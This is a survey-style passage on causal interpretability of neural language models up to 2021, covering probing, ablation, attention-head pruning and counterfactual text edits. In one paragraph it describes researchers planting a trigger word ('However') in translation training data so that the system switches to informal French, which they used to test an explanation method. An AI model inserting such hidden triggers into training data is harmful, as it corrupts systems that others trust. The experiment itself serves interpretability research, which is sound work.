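# Causal methods for explaining neural language-processing models up to 2021, and how they were validated

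## What a causal explanation of a language model is

A causal explanation of a neural network describes which changes to its input or inner workings would have changed its output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began to look for such explanations in the second half of the 2010s. By then, neural networks translated, classified and predicted text better than earlier systems, but they did so through millions of learned numbers that nobody could read as rules. In a causal experiment, a researcher changes one thing, such as a word in the input or a value inside the network, leaves the rest alone, runs the network again and compares the two outputs.

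### The models and their parts

Many of the earlier experiments used recurrent networks, especially the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each word draw directly on other words in the text. The two Transformers researchers usually studied were Google's BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that these models clearly outperformed their predecessors, though it was unclear why, and that older ways of inspecting networks neuron by neuron had long since become impractical at this scale.

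A Transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every word has a representation, a vector of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). Each position in that vector is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation. Each layer also contains attention heads, which move information between words, such as from "nurse" to a later "she". Neurons, attention heads and layers are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can manipulate separately.

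### Encoded information and used information

The most common way to study representations in these years was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some concept from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the procedure formally. A model f maps a text x to an output ŷ, computing a representation f_l(x) at layer l. The researcher freezes f and trains a separate classifier g to predict a concept z from f_l(x). For example, f might classify reviews as positive or negative, while g predicts the part of speech of each word. If g does well, the representation must contain that information in some form. But the probe doesn't use ŷ, so g's accuracy is no evidence that f relies on parts of speech to classify reviews.

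Another worry is that the probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can only solve by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy. A selective probe is better evidence that the information is in the representation, but it is not evidence of how the model uses that information.

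Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that gap directly with networks trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They trained one version of each network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 from a large dataset, so tense could not help it choose the answer. They trained another version on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. For one LSTM-based network, the probe scored 82.8% on the version trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the other, with chance at 50%.

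Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks of the same design started with random vectors and were trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The control was imperfect, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set only about 89% of the time, and the experiment did not include Transformers. Still, a few stray present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain two nearly identical scores.

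In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found the same gap in BERT. A linear probe could tell from BERT's final representations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when they removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and not afterwards. Such a result shows only whether a model uses information at a given point in the network and for a given task.

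Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov contrasts the amnesic result with a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted the internal states of a recurrent language model in the direction a probe indicated. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. The two experiments studied different concepts in different models, so their results can both be right. Researchers could not have learned from a probe's accuracy alone whether the model used the information the probe found.

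Another family of methods scores each input word by its importance to a prediction. LIME, a popular example from 2016, fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour around one input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that LIME is causal in a modest sense, because altering a network's input is an intervention. But two networks that behave identically get the same LIME explanation, even if they work differently inside. Word scores also poorly capture properties such as topic or tone, which don't belong to any single word.

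### Observing and intervening

Researchers borrowed the vocabulary of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to explain models in terms of such properties. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) introduces this vocabulary with the example of a classifier that labels political news articles as positive or negative. The classifier might be responding to the adjectives in an article or to the politician the article is about. These influences are hard to separate because a commentator's choice of adjectives depends partly on whom she is writing about.

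Suppose the classifier ignores adjectives and gives each of 100 articles about politician A a 0.8 probability of being positive, and each of 100 articles about politician B a 0.3 probability. Suppose also that 90 of the articles about A contain flattering adjectives, but only 10 of those about B do. An observer who sorts the articles by their adjectives will find an average probability of 0.75 for those with flattering adjectives and 0.35 for the rest, and may well conclude that adjectives strongly affect the classifier's predictions. But if someone rewrote all 200 articles to contain flattering adjectives, and then rewrote all 200 to contain none, the average would be 0.55 both times.

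The rewriting is an intervention: it sets a variable to a chosen value instead of waiting to see what value it takes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(T = 1), where T is the variable that someone sets, also called the treatment. The average treatment effect compares the mean outcome Y under the two settings:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

In the example, the causal effect of the adjectives is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0, while the difference between the observed groups, E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], is 0.40. The politician is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (the adjectives) and the outcome (the classifier's verdict). Feder and colleagues were also concerned with the reverse mistake, in which a classifier that responds only to adjectives can look politically biased because its verdicts correlate with the names in the articles.

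A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as how a classifier would have labelled a particular article if its adjectives had been different and everything else the same. Pearl places association, intervention and counterfactuals on three rungs of a ladder. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to research on language models and hold that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Probe accuracy belongs on the lowest rung, and an experiment that changes a representation and measures the average change in output over a set of prompts belongs on the middle one. They argue that such an experiment shows only that intervening at that location changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. More evidence would be needed to show that the location is *the* mechanism, or that the effect carries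 over to new kinds of input.

### How far a network escapes the fundamental problem

A patient either takes a drug or does not, so no one can observe both outcomes for the same patient at the same time. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers work around it by assigning treatments at random or by making assumptions about the data they have. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a review of the wider field, lists the three usual assumptions: nothing links the treatment to the potential outcomes once the measured confounders are accounted for; every subject had some chance of receiving either treatment; and the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects.

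Much of this difficulty disappears with a trained network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can produce the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention. They can run GPT-2 on "The nurse said that", note the probabilities of "he" and "she", and run it again with one neuron held at a different value. The weights stay the same and the arithmetic is repeatable, so the change to the neuron accounts for the whole difference in the probabilities. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or set as precisely.

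When a model writes text by random sampling, a researcher who intervenes and generates the text again gets a fresh sample, so some of the difference from the original is due to chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that working out what a particular sentence would have been requires holding the sampling noise fixed. It also requires choosing a mathematical description of that noise, since two descriptions can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. Experiments that compare the probabilities a model computes avoid this complication.

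Changes to abstract concepts in the input are harder to specify than changes to neurons. "Set this neuron to zero" is an exact instruction, but "write the same article about a different politician" leaves open what else should change, because the politician influences the topics, the other people mentioned and the choice of words. Feder and colleagues remark that a classifier could probably still work out who an article was about with the name deleted. The review by Feder, Keith and colleagues gives the example of turning an American text into a British one. "Colors" should obviously become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as a consequence of where the text comes from.

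The network will produce a prediction for any text, but someone has to supply the text with the concept changed. When CausaLM appeared, rewriting by hand was too slow for large datasets, and CausaLM judged the text generators of the time unable to change one concept while preserving everything else. Better generators make the rewriting easier, but researchers still have to decide what should be preserved.

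### Four places to intervene

The experiments of this period fall into four groups according to what the researcher changed.

| Place | Typical intervention | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Replace a name or a gendered word | Whether the output depends on that property of the text |
| Single components | Switch off or reset a neuron or an attention head | Whether that component carries an effect |
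| Information in a representation | Erase one concept from the vector and keep the rest | Whether later computation relies on the concept at that point |
| Whole representations | Insert the representation computed from another input | Whether it plays the part of a particular step in a proposed algorithm |

The place where a researcher intervenes determines what remains unknown. Editing the input can show that a classifier reacts to gender, but not where in the network this happens. Resetting neurons shows where an effect occurs, but often not what the neurons represent, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. It also takes much more computation when neurons act together, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Elazar and colleagues gave this as a reason to work on representations instead, where a researcher can remove a concept without knowing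 which neurons hold it. Removing a concept requires labelled examples of it, however. Researchers who swap whole representations must propose an algorithm before they can interpret the result as a step in it.

Later reviews classify these methods slightly differently. In their section on explaining models, Feder, Keith and colleagues distinguish edited texts, altered activations, altered representations and the study of mediators, which are components through which a change in the input reaches the output. Their categories are close to those in the table, although they list the work of Vig and colleagues under both activations and mediators. Mueller and colleagues sort studies by the internal unit involved, such as full layers, neurons and attention heads, or directions that span many neurons, and treat input editing mainly as part of the earlier history. They list amnesic probing under both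 layers and directions, which is reasonable because the method removes directions from a layer's representation.

Joshi and colleagues list inputs, activations, representations and parameters (the learned weights). The table has no row for parameters, which makes CausaLM hard to place. It removes a concept from the representation, so it belongs in the third row, but it does this by retraining the network that produces the representation. The line between components and representations is also partly a matter of scale, because a layer's representation is all of its neurons taken together. The four places overlap, but they are a good enough guide to what each experiment can answer.

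The first phase of this research runs from 2016 to 2021, and the research became a recognisable line of work in 2020. Before then, researchers had run scattered experiments, most of them on recurrent networks, in which they switched units off or adjusted them to see what would happen. Several general methods then appeared close together. Vig and colleagues released their mediation analysis in April 2020, the CausaLM preprint followed in May and amnesic probing in June, and the first studies that swapped representations between inputs date from the same year. The field was still small enough for Vig and colleagues to cover the other causal work on NLP models in a few sentences, listing the 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, amnesic probing and CausaLM.

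## Disabling and adjusting units inside trained networks, 2016 to 2019

Most of the experiments before 2020 used ablation, disabling part of a trained network, usually by setting its values to zero. A few researchers also set units to values they expected to push the output in a chosen direction.

### Erasing dimensions and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasure as a general way to explain language models. They trained small networks on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, using ready-made word vectors with 50 dimensions. They then set one dimension to zero for every word and recorded the change in the loss S, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The importance of dimension d is the average relative change over a set of examples E:

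I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e without d) − S(e)] / S(e)

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its reported scores follow this sign: positive when erasure hurts, negative when it helps.)

With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues deleted it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. When they deleted that one too, importance spread over most of the others. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech was 91.2% with every dimension present and 91.4% with both removed. The two dimensions correlated with word frequency, and the only task that clearly suffered was predicting that frequency, where the squared error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. A high importance score therefore showed only that one trained network depended on a dimension, since a retrained network could do the same task without it.

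The same formula works for words. On film reviews, "greatest" scored 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network, which was also the least accurate of the three. Negative scores pointed to words that misled a model, such as "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

To explain whole decisions, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a model's label. Trying every combination would take too long, so they trained a second model by trial and error to choose the words. It earned a reward of 1/|D| for changing the label by deleting |D| words, and nothing otherwise. On hotel reviews it often picked out phrases about the right aspect, such as the rooms or the service, but with an LSTM it sometimes deleted passages about something else. Li and colleagues took this as a weakness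 of the LSTM, but the deletions might also have changed the label because reviews with gaps are unlike those the LSTM was trained on.

### Ranking and steering neurons in translation

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons without deciding beforehand what they should represent. They trained 18 LSTM models, most of them to translate English into one of five languages, and guessed that a neuron matters if similar neurons appear in separately trained models. One of their rankings scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

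They tested the rankings by zeroing neurons in the encoder, the part of the network that processes the source sentence. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered BLEU, a standard 0–100 score for overlap with reference translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. Both interventions disabled the same number of neurons, so the number disabled can't explain the difference.

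They also tried to steer translations. To change a verb's tense, they found the neuron that best predicted the tense in the translation and set its activation to a value based on its averages for past and present verbs. With this one neuron they turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Their best success rates were 37% for changing number and 21% for changing gender, each with five neurons.

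Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. Gender is also difficult to change in Spanish because most nouns have a fixed gender, so a translation can often change gender only by changing the noun. In one of their examples, the translation of "parties" in "interested parties" changed from *partes* to *partidos*, a word more often used for political parties.

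### How one LSTM keeps track of grammatical number

Two teams studied the same LSTM, a network with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Researchers call a noun like "cars" an attractor, and count the network as correct if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet".

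Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, zeroed each unit in turn. Two had an exceptional effect:

| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet…" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop under 10 points |
| "The boy near the cars greets…" | 87.2% | Drop under 10 points | 54.2% |
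| "The boy greets…" | 100% | Drop under 10 points | Drop under 10 points |
| Wikipedia sentences of mixed types | 93.9% | 75.3% | Drop under 10 points |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the network failed to keep track of plural subjects without unit 776 and singular subjects without unit 988, but only when another noun came between the subject and the verb. Testing on the Wikipedia sentences alone would not have shown that unit 988 was important.

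The equations of an LSTM help to explain how the two units work. At each word t, a unit updates its memory C by

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

where C̃_t is new information, the input gate i_t controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate f_t controls how much of the old memory remains. When the subject arrives, the matching number unit stores its number. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, which protects the memory from other nouns.

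Lakretz and colleagues also identified a group of units whose activity predicted how deeply a word was embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure. One of them, unit 1150, was active from subject to verb, and its connections pushed the gates of both number units towards holding their memory. Zeroing the whole group reduced agreement accuracy across intervening nouns, significantly in most conditions, compared with zeroing 1,000 random groups of the same size. They reported no result for zeroing unit 1150 alone, so the evidence for its particular role comes from its activity and connections.

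No single unit was essential for easy sentences, but Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that carried the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten together reduced accuracy on these sentences.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had adjusted the same LSTM's states a year earlier. The experiment went as follows:

1. They ran the LSTM on sentences with an attractor between subject and verb, and trained four probes to predict the verb's number. Each probe used either the hidden state or the memory cells of one layer.
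2. They ran the LSTM on a test sentence and paused it just after the subject.
3. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct number and calculated the gradient of the error E with respect to the state h, meaning how the error would respond to a small change in each value. They then moved the state so as to reduce the error: h′ = h − η ∂E/∂h, with η = 0.5.
4. They let the LSTM process the remaining words and compared its probabilities for the two verb forms.

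They intervened at the subject because, on sentences that the LSTM would get wrong, the probes were already less accurate at that point, before any attractor had appeared. They changed the state more when a probe's prediction was worse, so a state from which the probe confidently predicted the correct number hardly changed.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsensical ones with the same grammar. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM went from slightly favouring "suggest" to clearly favouring "suggests". Its predictions for the other words barely changed, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

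The nudge's effect is good evidence that the probes had found a direction that affects later computation. But the LSTM still chose the wrong verb in 14.6% of the ordinary sentences, so correcting the state this way was often not enough. The nudge also depends on knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to improve the LSTM on new text.

Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always encoded the right grammatical number, even when the LSTM predicted the wrong verb. They suspected that the units tracking the latest noun interfered. If so, the faulty information that Giulianelli and colleagues found may have been mostly outside units 776 and 988, but neither team tested this.

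### Removing attention heads

Transformers seemed to have far more attention heads than they needed. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in a large English–French translation model and in a BERT model trained on natural language inference, without retraining either. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translations. At their significance threshold, about one head in 96 would appear significant by chance. No removal changed the original BLEU score of 36.05 by more than 0.53 points.

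They could reduce most layers to their single best head without a significant loss, as long as they left the other layers alone. The main exception was the last layer of the attention that links the translation to the source sentence, where the loss was over 13 points. When they removed heads from all layers, starting with those that had the lowest gradient-based scores, they could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply, even though most heads could be removed individually.

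Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more by training the network while they pruned it. They multiplied each head's output by a gate g that could close to zero, and added a penalty to the training loss for every gate likely to stay open:

L = L_translation + λ Σ [1 − P(g_i = 0)]

A larger λ closes more gates. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a similar surplus of heads in a simplified mathematical model, where about one head per hidden feature was enough with two modified forms of attention.

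However, the encoder kept learning during pruning, and some roles moved between heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations. The result therefore shows how few heads an encoder can work with after adapting, which may be fewer than the original encoder used. When Voita and colleagues pruned every type of attention, they removed 86 of 144 heads (about 60%) and lost 0.24 BLEU, whereas Michel and colleagues could remove 20% without retraining. Retraining probably explains much of this gap, although the models and data also differed.

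### General damage and the choice of replacement value

Performance can fall after an ablation for two reasons, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, and only the fall it causes measures what the component contributed. In spoofing, the replacement value misleads those layers because it either resembles the value for a different input or creates a combination of values that never occurred in training.

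Replacing a component's value with zero is risky because its normal values may be far from zero. Later researchers have tried replacing it with an average, the value from another input chosen at random, or the value from a closely matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. Vig and colleagues used matched inputs in their 2020 study of gender bias. Li and Janson consider matched inputs the best of the earlier methods where good pairs exist, but someone has to construct the pairs, and the replacement may still carry some information about the original input.

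Their own method uses the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss. A random replacement that is independent of the input can't do better on average than the best constant, so any extra loss it causes must be spoofing. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to":

| Replacement value | Loss with the best constant, as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Agreement with matched inputs on the ranking of components (1 = identical) |
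|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for almost nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing. The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important, as the last column shows. It can change the apparent size of a mechanism as well. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers have to keep more components to preserve performance when they zero the rest than when they replace the rest with averages.

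Zeroing can even reverse the sign of an effect. A Transformer adds up its components' outputs and rescales the total before it scores possible next words. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that zeroing one head in the last layer of a small model could raise the correct word's score, even when that head had been adding to it.

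Replacing a unit's value with its average instead of zero may give it a value that never occurs in practice, and using values from random inputs gives noisy results unless researchers use many inputs. Zeroing is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments, but notes that zero is arbitrary and repeats the experiments with averages.

All the ablations from 2016 to 2019 described above used zeros, which could cause general damage or act as a misleading signal, but these concerns do not apply equally to every result. In the LSTM, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy for plural subjects but had little effect on singular ones, which is hard to explain as general damage. Accuracy in the sentences with a noun between the subject and verb also fell to around 50%. It would probably have fallen well below that if zero had acted as a strong signal for the opposite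 number. Because zeroing is a harsh replacement, the small effects of removing single attention heads are more surprising and need another explanation.

### Backup by other units

One explanation is that other components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the drop in score.

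Earlier researchers had suggested that backup comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda measured the same compensation for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The two researchers found such compensation in models of several sizes and families, though it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the output improved the prediction. This may be why some of the removals by Michel and colleagues improved the translations,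 but nobody had measured compensation in that model at the time.

Testing a component in an intact network can miss its role as a backup, because it may contribute little until the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that normally adds 0.07 to the score of the correct name relative to the wrong one. Its contribution rose to 0.21 when the main heads for this task were removed, while that of a random head stayed near zero.

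Heads can also share a function while all are active. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies heads that shift answers towards remembered knowledge and away from what the image shows, in models that process both images and text. In one model, removing 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases removing any one of them alone would not have changed the answer. In another model the figure was 35.3%, so researchers can't assume that all models have the same amount of redundancy.

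Michel and colleagues qualified their conclusion, saying that most heads were redundant "given the rest of the model". Removing several components together gives a better test, as the ten short-range units in the LSTM had already shown. The number of combinations is again the obstacle, since 96 heads form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three.

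## Changing the input text and watching the prediction

The most direct causal experiment is to edit one feature of the text and leave the network unchanged. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a writer is angry as 0.62 for "My brother says the flat is too noisy" and 0.54 for "My sister says the flat is too noisy". Only one word differs, so the effect of changing "brother" to "sister" on this prediction is 0.54 − 0.62 = −0.08.

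This drop alone doesn't show that the classifier responds to gender. If changing "flat" to "apartment" also lowered the probability by 0.08, the classifier might just be sensitive to small changes in wording. Researchers therefore average the change over many pairs, and ideally compare the result with the effect of edits that should make no difference.

Whether a model's prediction should change depends on the edit. An anger classifier should probably ignore a change from "brother" to "sister", but it should react if "too noisy" becomes "wonderfully quiet". Researchers have used both kinds of edit, the first mostly to look for bias and the second to check whether a model has learned its task.

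### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average formally. For a classifier f and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0),

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

This is the average treatment effect with the classifier's output as the outcome. The subscript g stands for the process that generates the inputs x, so the same concept may affect a classifier's output differently for hotel reviews than for film reviews. The definition assumes that someone can change C without changing any other concept.

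Goyal and colleagues worked with images, where it is sometimes easy to change one feature and leave the rest alone. They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with each bar either red or green. They could recolour a bar without moving or resizing it, and so measure the true effect of colour by running a network on both versions. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the effect was 0.00, although the network's average outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21. When those proportions were 99% and 1%, the network did use colour, and the effect was 0.58, but the average outputs differed by 1.00.

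For photographs of faces, exact edits were impossible, so they trained a generative model to draw the counterfactuals. On the bars, where the true effect was known to be 0.58, one version of this method estimated 0.59, but another estimated 0.30. They warn that a generator can pick up the same correlations as the data, for example by adding cars when someone asks for bicycles. They suggest checking that the estimated effect of the class label itself is large and that the estimated effect of a random, irrelevant mark is close to zero.

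Changing a single concept in a text is hard because the words that express it may be scattered through the document, and grammar ties them to other words. Researchers have worked around this in four ways: perturbing texts at random, filling in templates, paying people to rewrite texts and training models to rewrite them.

### Random perturbation and surrogate models

LIME doesn't need meaningful edits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction in four steps:

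1. They delete random selections of words from the text, producing thousands of shortened versions.
2. They run the classifier f on each version z.
3. They give each version a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Versions close to the original count for more.
4. They fit a linear model g, which has one coefficient per word and may use only a limited number of words, so as to make Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² small.

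The linear model is called a surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high coefficients to "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

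Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, so the correct explanation was known. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used. A linear surrogate is less suitable when words interact. If a classifier treats "not bad" as praise and "bad" as criticism, the effect of deleting "not" depends on whether "bad" remains, and a single coefficient can't express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose reporting how well the surrogate fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the surrogate also adds uncertainty.

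A translation system produces a whole sentence instead of a label. To explain such systems, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reconstructs it. Random noise in the vector yields variants of the sentence. They translated 100 variants of each sentence and fitted a regression for every word y_j in the original translation:

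P(y_j appears) = σ(θ_j · φ)

Here φ records which of the original source words remain in a variant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A large coefficient in θ_j means that the corresponding source word is strongly associated with y_j.

They tested the method by planting a bias in a translation system's training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs in which the French was informal, added "However" to the start of the English, and mixed them with a million pairs that didn't contain the word. The trained system translated a sentence beginning with "However" informally, and the regression linked that word to the informal pronoun *tu*. When they deleted "However", the translation became formal. Applied to Microsoft's Azure translation service, the method linked "doctor" to masculine French words and "charming" to feminine ones.

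The deletion of "However" is better evidence than the regression because nothing else in the sentence changed. The autoencoder may replace several related words at once, and φ doesn't record what replaced them, so a coefficient can include the effect of another change made at the same time. LIME has less of this problem because it deletes words without regard to their meaning.

### Templates and word swaps

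A template is a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap. For instance, "NAME feels EMOTION about the exam", with 20 names and 10 emotions, gives 200 sentences. Every name occurs equally often with every emotion, so the two are uncorrelated. The difference between the average predictions for men's and women's names is therefore the effect of changing the names. Feder and colleagues tested CausaLM on a template corpus that varies gender and race.

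Word lists can also be applied to existing text, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) recount in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. In 2018, Lu and colleagues swapped each gendered word for its counterpart, changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late". They did not change names, even when a name and a pronoun referred to the same person. A year later, Maudslay and colleagues added pairs of names to the swaps. In Spanish or Hebrew, changing the gender of a noun requires changing the words that agree with it, and Zmigrod and colleagues built a statistical model to do this. Shen and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers by swapping words with similar meanings, and found that the scores could differ significantly.

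Templates give the researcher the most control, but their results apply to a narrow set of sentences. Even swapping a man's name for a woman's may change more than gender, since names can also suggest age, class or ethnicity. Using many names helps only if the men's and women's names are alike in these respects.

### Human rewriting

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to make changes that couldn't be made with a word list. They asked workers to reverse the verdict in 2,500 IMDb film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. They spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, which also covered natural language inference, cost $10,778.14.

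They then trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, on the revised versions, or on both:

| Training data | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The LSTM trained on original reviews was only slightly better than chance on the revised ones, so it must have relied heavily on text the workers had not changed. Kaushik and colleagues read the coefficients of simpler classifiers and found that they treated "romantic" as a positive word and "horror" as a negative one. Training on both versions removed these associations, because the same genre words now appeared in favourable and unfavourable reviews. The LSTM's low accuracy was partly due to its small training set. When it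 was trained on 19,000 original reviews, its accuracy on the revised ones rose to 68.0%.

Two workers revised each review, and they often changed different parts of it. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by less for long reviews than for short ones. A rewritten review is therefore one of many possible counterfactuals. The workers also seem to have changed more than the sentiment. BERT learned to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Both sets were about half positive and half negative, so sentiment alone can't explain that accuracy.

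In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets. In most cases the experts had built the original datasets, and their changes usually altered the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every version right.

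In one test, Gardner and colleagues gave a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, pairs of sentences in which an edit changed the word a phrase belonged to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 30%. This supports the researchers' explanation that the parser had a fixed preference for one of the two words and largely ignored the rest of the phrase.

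Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the edited examples were simply harder than the originals. On four of the datasets, people lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the models lost between 4.6 and 15.2. Writing an edit usually took one to three minutes, but parsing examples took fifteen. They stress that a contrast set can only show that a model fails, since a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody wrote.

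### Automatic rewriting

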